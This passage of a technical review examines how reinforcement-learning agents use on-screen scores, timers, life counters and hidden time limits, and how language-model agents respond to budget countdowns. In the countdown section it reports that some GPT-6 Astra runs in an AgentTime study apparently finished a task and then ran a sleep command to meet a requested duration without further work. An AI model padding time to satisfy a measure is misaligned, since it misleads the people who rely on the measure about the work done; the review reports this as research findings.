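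*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) uses two checks of whether a saliency map reflects the network. The first replaces the network's parameters with random ones, which should make a faithful map look very different. The second starts from an obscured image and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's confidence in its action should rise quickly. Both checks are worth running, but a map of the Amidar agent could pass them without showing what the agent used the score for.

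### Choosing between two balls in Pong

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, used saliency to generate hypotheses and then tested one by changing the score. They built a version of Pong with two balls. The first ball follows the usual rules, so the agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it gets past the agent. The second ball passes through the opponent's paddle, and the agent gains a point each time it hits this ball and loses one each time it misses.

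Beylier's team trained 50 A2C agents on this game. By their saliency measure, these agents depended on the displayed scores more than agents trained on two simpler versions of Pong. To see whether this affected play, the team put the agents in situations where both balls arrived at the same moment but too far apart for the paddle to reach both. Each agent faced 100 such situations for each of the 861 combinations of displayed scores (0 to 20 for the opponent and 0 to 40 for the agent), making 86,100 choices in total.

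The agents' preference between the balls shifted with the displayed scores, in ways that varied from agent to agent. The researchers sorted the agents into five groups by pattern. Agents in one group mostly went for the ordinary ball until their own score neared 40, then tended to choose the second ball. The game ends when the agent reaches 41. In another group, the preference depended on whether the opponent's score was below or above 10.

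The change near 40 looks like sensible play. Early in a match, an agent that hits the second ball gains a point but loses one by missing the ordinary ball, so it breaks even. At 40 points, hitting the second ball ends the match with the agent a point up, provided the game stops before the agent loses a point for the missed ball. If the agent returns the ordinary ball instead, it immediately loses a point for missing the second one and gains a point only if the ordinary ball later gets past the opponent. Hitting the second ball is therefore a better choice at 40 than earlier, and the agent can tell only from the score that the match has reached this stage. However, the argument applies fully only to the last point, and the paper does not give the exact score at which the agents began to switch.

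When the opponent reaches 10 points, the rules stay the same, but the score on the screen gains a second digit, so the image changes more than it does from 8 to 9. Those agents may have learned to respond to the extra digit. Even the sensible pattern is not quite reassuring, because only some of the 50 agents showed it, though all of them trained on the same game.

The size of these effects is uncertain because Beylier's team rescaled each agent's preferences before comparing them. The patterns show which way a preference moved but not by how much. The team also did not measure whether the changes affected the agents' scores.

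An earlier calculation showed that in ordinary Pong, the score changes how many points a position is worth but not the best move. In the two-ball game, the score can also change the best move.

### Progress icons in Video Pinball

Some counters record progress that is not shown anywhere else on the screen. In Video Pinball, the player keeps a ball in play with flippers and can also nudge the table, but the game penalises nudging too often. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a DQN agent that did not use the flippers and steered the ball only by nudging.

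The agent first sent the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times. Icons at the bottom of the screen changed with each pass, and the fourth one earned an extra ball. After that, the player could not earn another until a ball was lost. The agent then moved the ball to a pipe at the top left and kept scoring there indefinitely. (The paper's main text has the four passes activating a score multiplier, while its appendix has them earning the extra ball.)

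The researchers traced the agent's decisions back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. The heat maps highlighted the icons while the agent was making its four passes. Once the icons were complete, the highlighting moved from them to the top left pipe. The researchers concluded that the agent was "apparently tracking its progress" with the icons.

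This would be a legitimate use of a counter. The ball can be in the same place after two passes or four, but the best next move depends on the number of passes. An agent that sees only a quarter of a second of play has no record of how many passes it has made, so it needs the icons.

It is less certain that the agent used the icons this way, because the researchers did not alter them. A simple test would be to display a complete set after two passes and see whether the agent left for the other pipe. In the same paper, they ran a similar experiment on an image classifier. Many of the horse photographs in its training data had a source tag in one corner. The classifier became less confident that a photograph showed a horse when the researchers cut out the tag, and it labelled a car as a horse when they pasted one in. The pinball claim has no comparable support, and the Amidar results show that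 a bright patch on a heat map can accompany very different behaviour.

### Lives, oxygen and divers

An agent can use a life counter to estimate how much return it would lose by dying. Suppose an agent earns 0.05 points per step on average and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it could never die, its expected return would be 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 5 points. If it is on its last life and will die in T steps, its expected return is 5 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ), which is about 4.8 points for T = 300, 3.2 for T = 100, and 0.5 for T = 10. An agent with several long lives in reserve can expect close to 5 points in all three cases. The number of lives left therefore has little effect on expected return when death is far off, but makes about a tenfold difference when death is 10 steps away.

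The number of lives left can also change the best move. Suppose an agent can collect one extra point with a manoeuvre that kills it 30% of the time. On its last life, dying loses it about 5 points, so the expected loss is 1.5 points and the manoeuvre isn't worth it. With lives in reserve, dying loses only the time it takes to restart. If restarting takes ten steps, that is about 0.5 points, so the expected loss is below 0.15 and the manoeuvre is worth it. An agent that cannot see the life counter has to make the same choice in both cases. Ending the training episode at every lost life removes this difference, because the agent learns to treat each life as its last.

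There is little direct evidence on whether agents use life counters. The claims that Atrey and colleagues collected cover scores, an oxygen gauge and Enduro's countdown, but apparently no life counter. Zahavy and colleagues found that DQN's internal representations grouped the final moments of a game together, but this does not show that the network used a life counter to recognise its last life. In Seaquest, the groups matched the stages of the submarine's destruction, when it loses its colour, turns into drops and disappears, and the network could recognise these from the animation alone.

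Seaquest also has the clearest example of a display that an agent needs. Surfacing with at least one rescued diver refills the submarine's oxygen, and surfacing with six also earns a bonus, but the player loses a life by surfacing with none. Zahavy's team point out that only a few pixels on the screen show whether the submarine is carrying a diver, and therefore whether it is safe to surface.

The Seaquest DQN agent from Zahavy's team learned to avoid surfacing completely without a diver, and with one aboard it usually went up for air as its oxygen ran low. But having a diver aboard did not raise its value estimates, and it never collected more than two. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The team attributed this mainly to the long delay before collecting divers earns a reward, and to reward clipping, which shrinks the bonus.

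Other Seaquest agents have used the oxygen gauge with mixed success. According to Atrey's survey, Nikulin and colleagues (2019) reported an agent whose network focused on the gauge as it emptied and which then surfaced. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) found that their agent died mostly from suffocation and less often from collisions. An agent can therefore fail by using a display too little as well as too much. In a game like this, covering the whole bottom of the screen to remove the score would guarantee the first kind of failure, because it would also hide the gauge.

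### Tests on modified games

Researchers have since built better tools for telling shortcuts from sensible play. Blüml and colleagues argue that a drop in performance after a change to a game is weak evidence of a shortcut if the change made the game harder. They therefore focused on changes that people handle easily, such as different colours, stationary cars in the road-crossing game Freeway or a Kangaroo with no dangerous monkeys. They tested several kinds of agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, and performance fell for every kind, though IMPALA, which has a larger network, stayed above human level on average. For comparison, 128 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a modified version, and they adapted far better than the agents.

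The same standard applies to counters. A person doesn't need the score to play Amidar, so if an agent does worse when shown a false score, that counts against the agent. A human player would also do worse without the diver count in Seaquest, so an agent that did worse without it would have shown only that it had learned the rules. The score in two-ball Pong falls between these cases because it is useful for the final point but irrelevant for most of the match.

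The examples that Blüml's team describe mostly alter enemies, colours, speeds and layouts, so their results suggest that reliance on shortcuts is common but don't show how much of it involves counters. The team made these changes by overwriting the console's memory. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote the games from scratch, which lets an experimenter change any rule and hide any variable, including scores, after each step. They trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on modified versions, where performance usually fell and rarely improved. Their main result pools the modifications, so it does not isolate the effect of any one display.

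The speed of the new software may matter more for this question. Delfosse's team report that a PPO agent learning from images completes 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. In 2016, Zahavy's team suggested training an agent without the score pixels. That experiment would now take an afternoon, and a second run with a false life counter would take another hour.

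## Visible timers as a record of progress

In most games a running clock doesn't add points, but in a level that always unfolds the same way, each clock reading coincides with the same enemy or gap. An agent can then learn which button to press at each reading and collect the reward without using the rest of the picture.

### A corridor with two pits

Imagine a corridor 15 steps long. The agent moves one step to the right at each tick of a visible clock and chooses only whether to walk or jump. Pits lie at steps 5 and 12, and walking into one ends the episode. The agent earns 1 point for each step it completes and loses 1 point for each jump over solid ground, so a perfect run earns 15 points without discounting.

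A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. One policy is to jump whenever a pit comes next, and another is to jump when the clock reads 5 or 12. In this corridor, both produce the same actions at the same times and earn 15 points, so further training there would not favour one over the other.

If the second pit is moved from step 12 to step 9, the pit-watching policy jumps at 5 and 9 and earns 15 points again. The clock policy jumps at 5, walks into the pit at 9 and ends with 8 points.

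Training on more levels helps only partly. Suppose the agent practises in both corridors. A policy that uses only the clock can no longer get a perfect score, but it can jump at steps 5, 9 and 12, waste one jump in each corridor and still earn 14 points. Looking at the pits would then gain the agent only one more point per episode. In a third corridor with a pit at step 7, the clock policy falls in after earning 6 points.

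### The scoreboard in Sonic the Hedgehog

Song and colleagues (2019) studied a Sonic agent that had learned something like the clock policy. In Sonic games, the player runs to the right past enemies, gaps and loops. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned three of these platform games into a test of whether agents can cope with unfamiliar levels, with 47 levels for training and 11 for testing. The test levels mostly reuse the objects and textures of the training levels in new layouts.

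The reward in this benchmark is proportional to how far right the player has moved, scaled so that reaching the end of a level earns 9,000. Finishing also earns a bonus of up to 1,000, which falls steadily to zero at 4,500 steps (about five minutes), when the episode ends.

Song's team trained agents until they reached a reward of 5,000 and measured their average reward on the 11 test levels from various starting positions. Saliency maps highlighted the timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. In a side-scrolling game, the background slides left as the player runs right, so it also records progress.

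The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, the agent saw only the scoreboard and still reached a training reward of 5,000. In the second, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle throughout training. They did this with two networks, NatureCNN (the design from the 2015 DQN paper) and the more complex IMPALA. The table gives the average test rewards from 2019.

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard covered | Gain |
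|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1052 | 1141 | 8.5% |
| IMPALA | 1130 | 1250 | 10.6% |

The gains are about two and three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. The main text does not give the number of runs, so we can't say how precise the averages are. Chance is a less likely explanation because both networks improved.

Covering the scoreboard also seems to have closed only a few per cent of the gap between training and test scores. The agents earned 5,000 on the training levels and little more than 1,000 on the test levels, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the test runs began at various points. The backgrounds, or unfamiliarity with the new layouts, must account for most of the rest of the gap.

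The scoreboard-only result is harder to interpret. Every Sonic level starts with the clock, points and ring count at zero, so an agent that sees only these cannot tell at first which of 47 levels it is in. It may have learned a general habit of running right and jumping often, or it may have used the points and rings to identify the level, since a player who collects ten rings in the first eight seconds is probably in one particular level. The main text does not say whether this agent trained on all 47 levels, and it gives no test reward for it. The researchers also did not cover the timer alone, so their experiments show the effect of the whole scoreboard rather than of the clock.

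The Sonic clock belongs to the state by the test proposed earlier, because the finishing bonus and the moment when the episode stops both depend on it. But the bonus falls by only about 0.2 points per step, and Nichol and colleagues note that discounting may hide it from the agent. The best plan is to hurry whatever the clock reads, so an agent that can't see the clock loses almost nothing.

### What stays the same between levels

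Song's team wrote down a simple model of what went wrong. Let s be the state and θ the level. The agent's observation is

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f turns the state into features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the player, the enemies and the gaps. The function g_θ turns the state into features whose meaning depends on the level, and h combines the two into one image. In the corridor, f(s) is the distance to the next pit and g_θ(s) is the clock reading. A reading of 9 corresponds to a pit in one layout and to solid ground in another.

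A very small case shows why training does not get rid of g. Suppose that the state is a single number s and the correct action is 2s. The observation contains two numbers, s and θs, where θ is 1 in some levels and −1 in others. The policy multiplies them by weights k₁ and k₂ and adds the results:

action = k₁s + k₂θs

In a level with θ = 1, every pair of weights that adds up to 2 gives the correct action. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes weights in small steps that reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, they get the same updates because their inputs are identical, and they stop at k₁ = k₂ = 1. This policy is perfect in training, but in a level with θ = −1 the two terms cancel and the action is 0 whatever the state. Only training on both kinds of level pushes the weights toward k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 0.

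Song's team studied a larger version, in which f produced 100 numbers and g produced 1,000. They proved that in a one-step task, gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on g. In longer tasks, the gap between training and test results grew roughly with the square root of the size of g. The gap narrowed when they added layers to the policy or made its layers wider, even though neither change let the policy represent anything new.

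They also repeated the scoreboard-only experiment in this artificial setting by showing networks only the output of g, so the networks could do well only by memorising each level. NatureCNN managed this for 30 levels but not for 50, IMPALA for 2 but not for 5, and a larger IMPALA failed even with 2. In the Sonic experiment, however, IMPALA gained at least as much as NatureCNN when the scoreboard disappeared, so that result doesn't support the idea that bigger networks are safer.

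The model keeps the outputs of f and g in separate, fixed parts of the input, and Song's team point out that a penalty on the weights that read g would then solve the problem trivially. This simplification suits scoreboards better than scrolling clouds, because a scoreboard stays in one place, so an experimenter can cover it, while clouds overlap with things the agent needs to see.

### Sticky actions

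Another way to discourage memorised timing is to make the timing unreliable. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, explain that almost every game in the original Atari software was deterministic, so it began in the same state and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. The lookup table from scores to actions that Atrey's team suspected in Amidar would need this property.

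Machado's team tested an algorithm called the Brute to show how much an agent could gain from a game being deterministic. The Brute stores the sequences of actions it has tried, replays the best one and occasionally varies it at random. It never learns to interpret the screen. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy, *sticky actions*, has one parameter, ς. On every frame, the software carries out the agent's chosen action with probability 1 − ς and repeats the previous frame's action with probability ς. They recommend ς = 0.25. For an agent that chooses an action every four frames, a new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time and one frame late 19% of the time. About once in 250 choices, it has no effect on any of the four frames.

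The table shows average scores with and without sticky actions after 50 million frames of training. The scores date from 2017.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6909 | 308 | 3501 | 3123 |
| Beam Rider | 1132 | 428 | 4687 | 4552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1397 | 1431 |
| Space Invaders | 1432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

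The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN's changed by 11% at most. Machado's team trained DQN afresh with sticky actions, so the comparison shows that it can learn these games without fixed timing, but not whether it memorises timing when timing is fixed. They also reproduce a 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that gives more direct evidence on memorisation. An agent that had evolved in deterministic games did much worse once the experimenters added mild randomness, and one that had evolved with randomness held up better.

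Sticky actions should not make a game harder for an agent that responds to what it sees, and in practice they make it only slightly harder. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for Atari agents, reports that sticky actions usually lowered scores a little but did not change which of its two agents was better. The framework turns them on by default. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still beat the human benchmark with sticky actions, at slightly lower average scores. The paper attributes the drop to one part of the training method, which guesses the agent's action from the images and goes wrong when the software carries out a different one.

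Sticky actions leave the clock visible and the pits in place, though. In the corridor, the agent advances one step whether it walks or jumps, so the clock would still show its exact position. The two policies behave differently only if the agent can fall behind. If it starts from a standstill and the software ignores its first step, it reaches the first pit at step 6, but the clock policy has already jumped at step 5. Both policies will sometimes fail because the software repeats a walk when a jump is due, but only the clock policy also fails because the agent is late.

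A clock remains useful if delays are short compared with the length of a jump. The Sonic benchmark requires a weaker kind of stickiness, which delays a new action by at most one frame, or a sixtieth of a second. Nichol's team included an algorithm called JERK that ignores the images, explores by a simple rule and increasingly replays its best sequences of actions. With a million steps of practice on each test level, it averaged 1904, compared with 1489 for PPO and 2749 for Rainbow, an improved DQN. Song's team attribute the timer's usefulness to determinism, but their main text does not say whether they kept the benchmark's randomness. Even if they did, such a short delay would hardly have disturbed the link between the clock and the player's position.

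### Predicting the return and choosing the move

An agent can also come to depend on elapsed time because its value function needs it, even if its policy does not. In the original corridor, an agent with a pit ahead can still earn 11 points at step 5 but only 4 at step 12. The pits look the same, so the value function needs the clock to predict these different returns. The policy does not need it, because the right move is to jump both times. The score in ordinary Pong is likewise useful to the value function but unnecessary for the policy.

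*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, one of 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, which generates new levels automatically. The player earns 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing before that. Two levels open with equivalent scenes, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the opening positions are worth 7.9 and 6.1 points. The agent cannot see how long either level is, so to predict these values it has to recognise the level and remember its length. The backgrounds make this easy, since one is black and the other blue.

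PPO agents that learn from images usually use one network to both estimate value and choose actions. Training the value estimate therefore puts features such as "black background, short level" into layers that the policy also uses. When a new level has a black background, the policy responds to it even though the background is irrelevant to the right move. An on-screen clock could do similar harm, because an agent that has memorised a level's length can use the clock to work out how many steps remain.

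Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this memorising. The value estimate of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during a Ninja level, as the true value does. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this linear rise, and it did better on new levels. They also found that, across agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, those with less accurate value estimates tended to have higher test scores. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because adding levels makes memorising harder and also teaches the agent more about the game.

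Using separate networks for the policy and the value would address this, but Cobbe and colleagues had found that it makes training much worse. The reward signal that trains a policy is sparse and noisy, and the policy network learns many of its useful features from the value task. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the separate policy network a different extra task in their method, DAAC, which trains it to predict each action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. In the corridor, jumping at a pit is better than walking at both step 5 and step 12, so the advantage depends much less on the time remaining than the value does.

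A second method, IDAAC, also tries to remove information about time from the policy network directly. A small extra network receives the policy's features for two moments in the same episode and predicts which came first. The policy network trains to make that prediction no better than chance.

They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps and tested them on new levels. The table gives average scores over all 16 games and 10 runs, with PPO's score set to 100. PPG, from Cobbe and colleagues, separates policy learning from value learning for most of training but still uses the value estimate to shape the policy network.

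| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC did worse than PPG on the training levels and better on new ones, as we would expect if PPG's policy was still picking up level-specific cues. Two partial versions of DAAC support this explanation. One kept separate networks but trained the policy network to predict value, and the other added the advantage task to an ordinary shared network. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels in the four games where the researchers tested them.

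Actively erasing the sense of time through coin-toss training raised the average test score on these games by only 1.4 points, while the standard deviation of both averages was about 6. Most of the benefit came from keeping the value task away from the policy. Raileanu and Fergus say that they have no firm theory of why the advantage helps, and that ignoring the remaining steps will not suit every problem. Ignoring them would hurt an agent whose best move changes as time runs out, and the usual advice for such an agent is to add the remaining time to the input.

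### Countdowns for language-model agents

Agents built on language models often face tasks of this kind, with a limited number of tokens, tool calls or minutes. Software can report in text how much is left. This countdown is normally part of the state, since an agent with two searches left should behave differently from one with ninety. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether agents use the countdown well.

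The best-controlled study is *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026). Two copies of a model had four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract. Some pairs learned the time limit only at the start, and others also saw the remaining seconds at every turn. With GPT-5.1, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%, across 300 negotiations in each group. The offers were about equally good in both groups, but agents that saw the countdown accepted them more often. When the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds, the same model reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, so it was capable of negotiating one.

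Agents closed more deals with a line at each turn urging them to hurry because the deadline was approaching than with the countdown. That line didn't give the time left, so the number itself may not be what matters most. The countdown's effect also varied considerably between models. It made a statistically clear difference in five of ten configurations, but Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off closed 31% of deals with or without it.

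*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) gave web-search agents a running count of the tool calls they had used and had left. Without the count, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 of the 100 searches it was allowed, often stopping because it concluded that its answer was adequate or that it was stuck. Adding the count raised accuracy by 1 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. The display came with advice on how to spend the budget, so some of the gain may be due to the advice.

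A countdown might also make an agent stop too soon. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) study "context anxiety", in which a model gives up on a task that it has enough tokens to finish. They credit the term to the software company Cognition. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles that fitted well within their token limits. After controlling for model and puzzle size, they found that accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when a model's reasoning included complaints about running out of room. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that gives up cannot be right. The researchers also did not show the models a countdown, so the study establishes that models misjudge their limits but not that a display causes this.

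In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), agents saw a display of how full their context window was and received a warning near the limit. They could free space by replacing old material with a summary. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its answer, while three other models mostly summarised and carried on. When the limit was tight, Opus also scored below a baseline that summarised automatically. Opus seems to have stopped work early, but every agent that managed its own context had the display, so the experiment cannot show what Opus would have done without it.

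Telling the models when to act on the display also had a large effect. Devoto's team normally instructed them to consider summarising only when the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 first summarised at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token limit instead of about 84%. Without it, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored about 8 points below the automatic baseline at limits of 128,000 tokens or more.

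An agent can also treat the clock as the target. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on a task for a stated length of time and let them check the clock. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4%, and on the longest requests it typically stopped after about a third of the time. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent seemed to have finished the task and then ran a sleep command until the time was up, so it met the time request without doing any more work.

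## Hidden time limits and states that look the same

A visible clock can give an agent a shortcut, but hiding it causes a different problem when episodes stop at a fixed time. The same scene may appear early in an episode and just before its end, with very different amounts of reward still to come. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) offers two remedies. If the limit is part of the task, the designer can add the remaining time to the agent's input. Otherwise, the designer can change the learning target so that the limit no longer affects it.

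### Averaging two different targets

Suppose that every episode stops after T steps, numbered from 0 to T − 1. The return from step t is then a finite sum:

R(t, T) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹r_T₋₁

The sum has T − t terms, so it depends on how much time is left. An accurate value function therefore needs two inputs, the state and the remaining time:

v(s, T − t) = the expected value of R(t, T) when the agent is in state s at step t

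If an agent earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, its return is about 100 with 1,000 steps left, 63 with 100 left and 9.6 with 10 left. An agent that cannot see the time must give the same estimate in all three cases.

Bootstrapping makes this worse. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the learner moves its estimate for s towards one of two targets:

- r, if the episode has just reached its limit
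- r + γv(s′), if the episode goes on

If the time limit ends the episode on the step from s, the learning target is r; otherwise it is r + γv(s′). A time-aware agent can distinguish the two cases because it knows when the limit is due. An unaware agent gets both targets for the same s and learns their average. If the limit cuts off a fraction p of its visits to s, that average is r + (1 − p)γv(s′), as if the game ended at random with probability p.

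The probability that an episode ends in a given state depends on how the agent behaves. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in its starting state for all T steps of an episode, so that one in every T visits to that state ends the episode. If the agent always leaves immediately, none of its visits do. The environment therefore seems to change whenever the agent's policy changes.

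### A jump at the last moment

The *Last Moment* problem from the same paper has two states. In state A, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or jump to state B, which earns 1 point. The agent cannot leave state B and loses 1 point per step there. The best plan is to stay in A until the final step and then jump.

With a limit of 10 steps and no discounting, a jump at the final step earns 1 point. It earns 0 with two steps left, −1 with three left, and −8 at the start. A time-aware agent can learn a separate value for each case. An unaware agent must use the same policy in state A at every step. If it always jumps, it jumps at the start and loses 8 points. Jumping at random doesn't help, because the first jump is at least as likely to come at the first step as at the last. The unaware agent does best to stay in A and earn nothing.

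### A goal that is out of reach

Pardo's team built the *Two-Goal Gridworld* to show that a hidden time limit can spoil learning even when the best policy does not need a clock. The agent starts in a random cell and earns 50 points for reaching the top right cell or 20 for reaching the bottom left. It loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying put. The episode ends after 3 steps or when the agent reaches a goal. The agent learned with tabular Q-learning, which stores one estimate for each action in each cell, with γ = 0.99.

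A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49 points, since one move finishes the episode whether or not time is up. In any other cell, the agent may have one, two or three steps left. Pardo and colleagues count these cases equally, so the learner bootstraps from the next cell two times out of three:

v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γv(s′)) + ⅓(−1) = −1 + 0.66v(s′)

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 49, then 0.66 × 49 − 1 = 31.3, then 19.7, then 12.0. The table compares these estimates with the correct values for an agent that knows the time, ignoring the smaller goal.

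| Steps from the larger goal | Agent without a clock | Correct, 3 steps left | Correct, 2 steps left | Correct, 1 step left | Correct, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 |

The clearest error is in the fourth cell. An agent there cannot reach the goal in 3 steps, so it should stay put and earn 0. But it estimates 12.0 for setting off and only 0.66 × 12.0 = 7.9 for staying put, so it sets off. It is penalized for three moves and runs out of time one cell short of the goal.

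The value of 12.0 comes from combining different episodes. The fourth cell takes its value from the third, the third from the second and the second from the first, but no single episode is long enough to include all four moves. Pardo and colleagues point out that methods that learn from complete returns, without bootstrapping, avoid this error, but they still cannot solve the Last Moment problem, where the right action depends on the time.

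In the gridworld, a fixed plan for each cell is enough even when the agent can't see the clock, because an agent that sets off only from cells within three steps of a goal always arrives in time. But the missing clock does harm learning.

### Driving and hopping against the clock

In *Queue of Cars*, the agent drives behind a slow line of traffic and has to reach an exit 9 slots ahead. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward and a 10% chance of causing a crash, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 point at the exit.

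The best choice depends on the time left, even one slot from the exit. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and queuing 50%, so the agent should overtake. With two steps left, it should queue first and overtake only if that fails. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking first, which risks a crash that removes the second chance. Pardo and colleagues found that a PPO agent that saw the remaining time learned to adapt in this way. Agents that didn't see it learned a fixed mix of safe and dangerous actions for each position, and the mix differed between training runs.

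They then tested agents on 19 standard control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the agent moves the joints of a simulated body. Episodes were limited to 1,000 steps in every task but one, where the limit was 50. The only change was one extra input, the remaining time scaled between −1 and 1. On several tasks, the agents with this input did better and trained more steadily over 10 runs.

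With γ = 0.99, the ordinary agents often kept up at first but then stopped improving, as in the walking tasks Walker2d and Humanoid. Early in training, agents usually fall over before the time limit. As they improve, more of their episodes run to the end, and the conflicting targets become more common. With γ = 1, the ordinary agents often failed drastically, because a distant cut-off changes an undiscounted return as much as a near one.

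The value estimates show the cause. In a pole-balancing task, the expected return falls as time runs out. The time-aware agent learned this decline accurately, while the ordinary agent estimated the same value throughout.

Time-awareness also produced new behaviour in Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and whose episode ends if it falls. Trained with a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to hop and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining a little distance as it fell. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The ordinary agent did not learn it, and with γ = 1 it sometimes stood still to collect the bonus for staying upright.

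Ordinary agents often do reasonably well anyway, and Pardo's team suggest several reasons. An agent may hardly ever reach the limit, as in Atari games with a five-minute limit. Discounting may hide most of the conflict. The observation may also contain something that tracks the time, such as distance travelled. A progress signal that serves as a shortcut in one setting can therefore supply missing information about the state in another.

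### Learning past the limit

Throwing itself forward at step 299 is the right move for a robot whose task ends at step 300. It is a bad habit for a robot that should keep moving. In such tasks the limit is only a training device, which sends the agent back to a new starting point so that it gathers varied experience. The agent should then learn as if the episode had continued. Pardo and colleagues call their method for this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. It adds the estimated value of the last state s_T to the rewards collected before the cut-off:

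v(s) = the expected value of R(t, T) + γᵀ⁻ᵗv(s_T)

For the agent that earns 1 point per step, a state is worth 100 if play can go on forever. Ten steps before the limit, the agent will collect only 9.6 more discounted points in the episode, but the value of the last state adds 0.99¹⁰ × 100 = 90.4, for a total of 100. The value no longer depends on the clock, so the agent does not need to see one. In each update, the learner now uses the target r + γv(s′) at a timeout, as at any ordinary step, and uses r alone only for real endings such as a fall.

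In the gridworld, this gives the values in the last column of the table. The agent heads for the larger goal from everywhere, because even a long walk there is worth more than the 19 points available next to the smaller goal.

In Hopper and Walker2d, Pardo's team trained agents in 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. Agents that bootstrapped through the limit clearly beat ordinary PPO, including a version trained with the usual 1,000 steps. One hopper kept going for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. (The paper's introduction says its training episodes lasted 200 steps, not 300.) In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough for one target, but in 1,000-step tests the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than ordinary PPO.

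### Old timeouts in the replay buffer

Many agents store past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, a method called experience replay. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that large buffers can slow learning badly. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of Zhang and Sutton's experiments. In it, an agent crosses a grid to a fixed goal, loses 1 point per step and has 200 steps to reach the goal.

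The per-step penalty reverses the effect of a mishandled timeout. A cell 50 steps from the goal is worth −50, but treating a timeout there as an ending records it as −1, so the places where the agent ran out of time look attractive. The agent often runs out of time early in training, and a large buffer keeps those records long after the agent has learned to reach the goal.

In their version of the experiment, averaged over 30 runs, learning slowed sharply as the buffer grew when the agent treated timeouts as endings. When it bootstrapped through them, it learned much faster, and the buffer's size made almost no difference. The experiment used a small grid with a separate estimate for each cell, so it explains one cause of the slowdown but doesn't show how much that cause slows larger agents.

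### Choosing a remedy

How to treat a time limit depends on whether it will still apply when the agent does its real job. A match ends at the whistle, so the agent should see the remaining time and learn that nothing follows. A simulator may reset a walking robot every 20 seconds, but the robot's real job has no such limit, so the learner should bootstrap through the reset. If the robot is trained with a countdown, it may learn to fall over at the end. A player trained without one may save strength that it should have used before the whistle.

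Another drawback of the countdown is that an agent can use it as a shortcut, as with the Sonic timer. Pardo and colleagues mention, as a point of interest, that a clock lets an agent learn a policy that ignores the state, which can be easier to learn. But such a policy can fail when the layout changes, as in the corridor with two pits.

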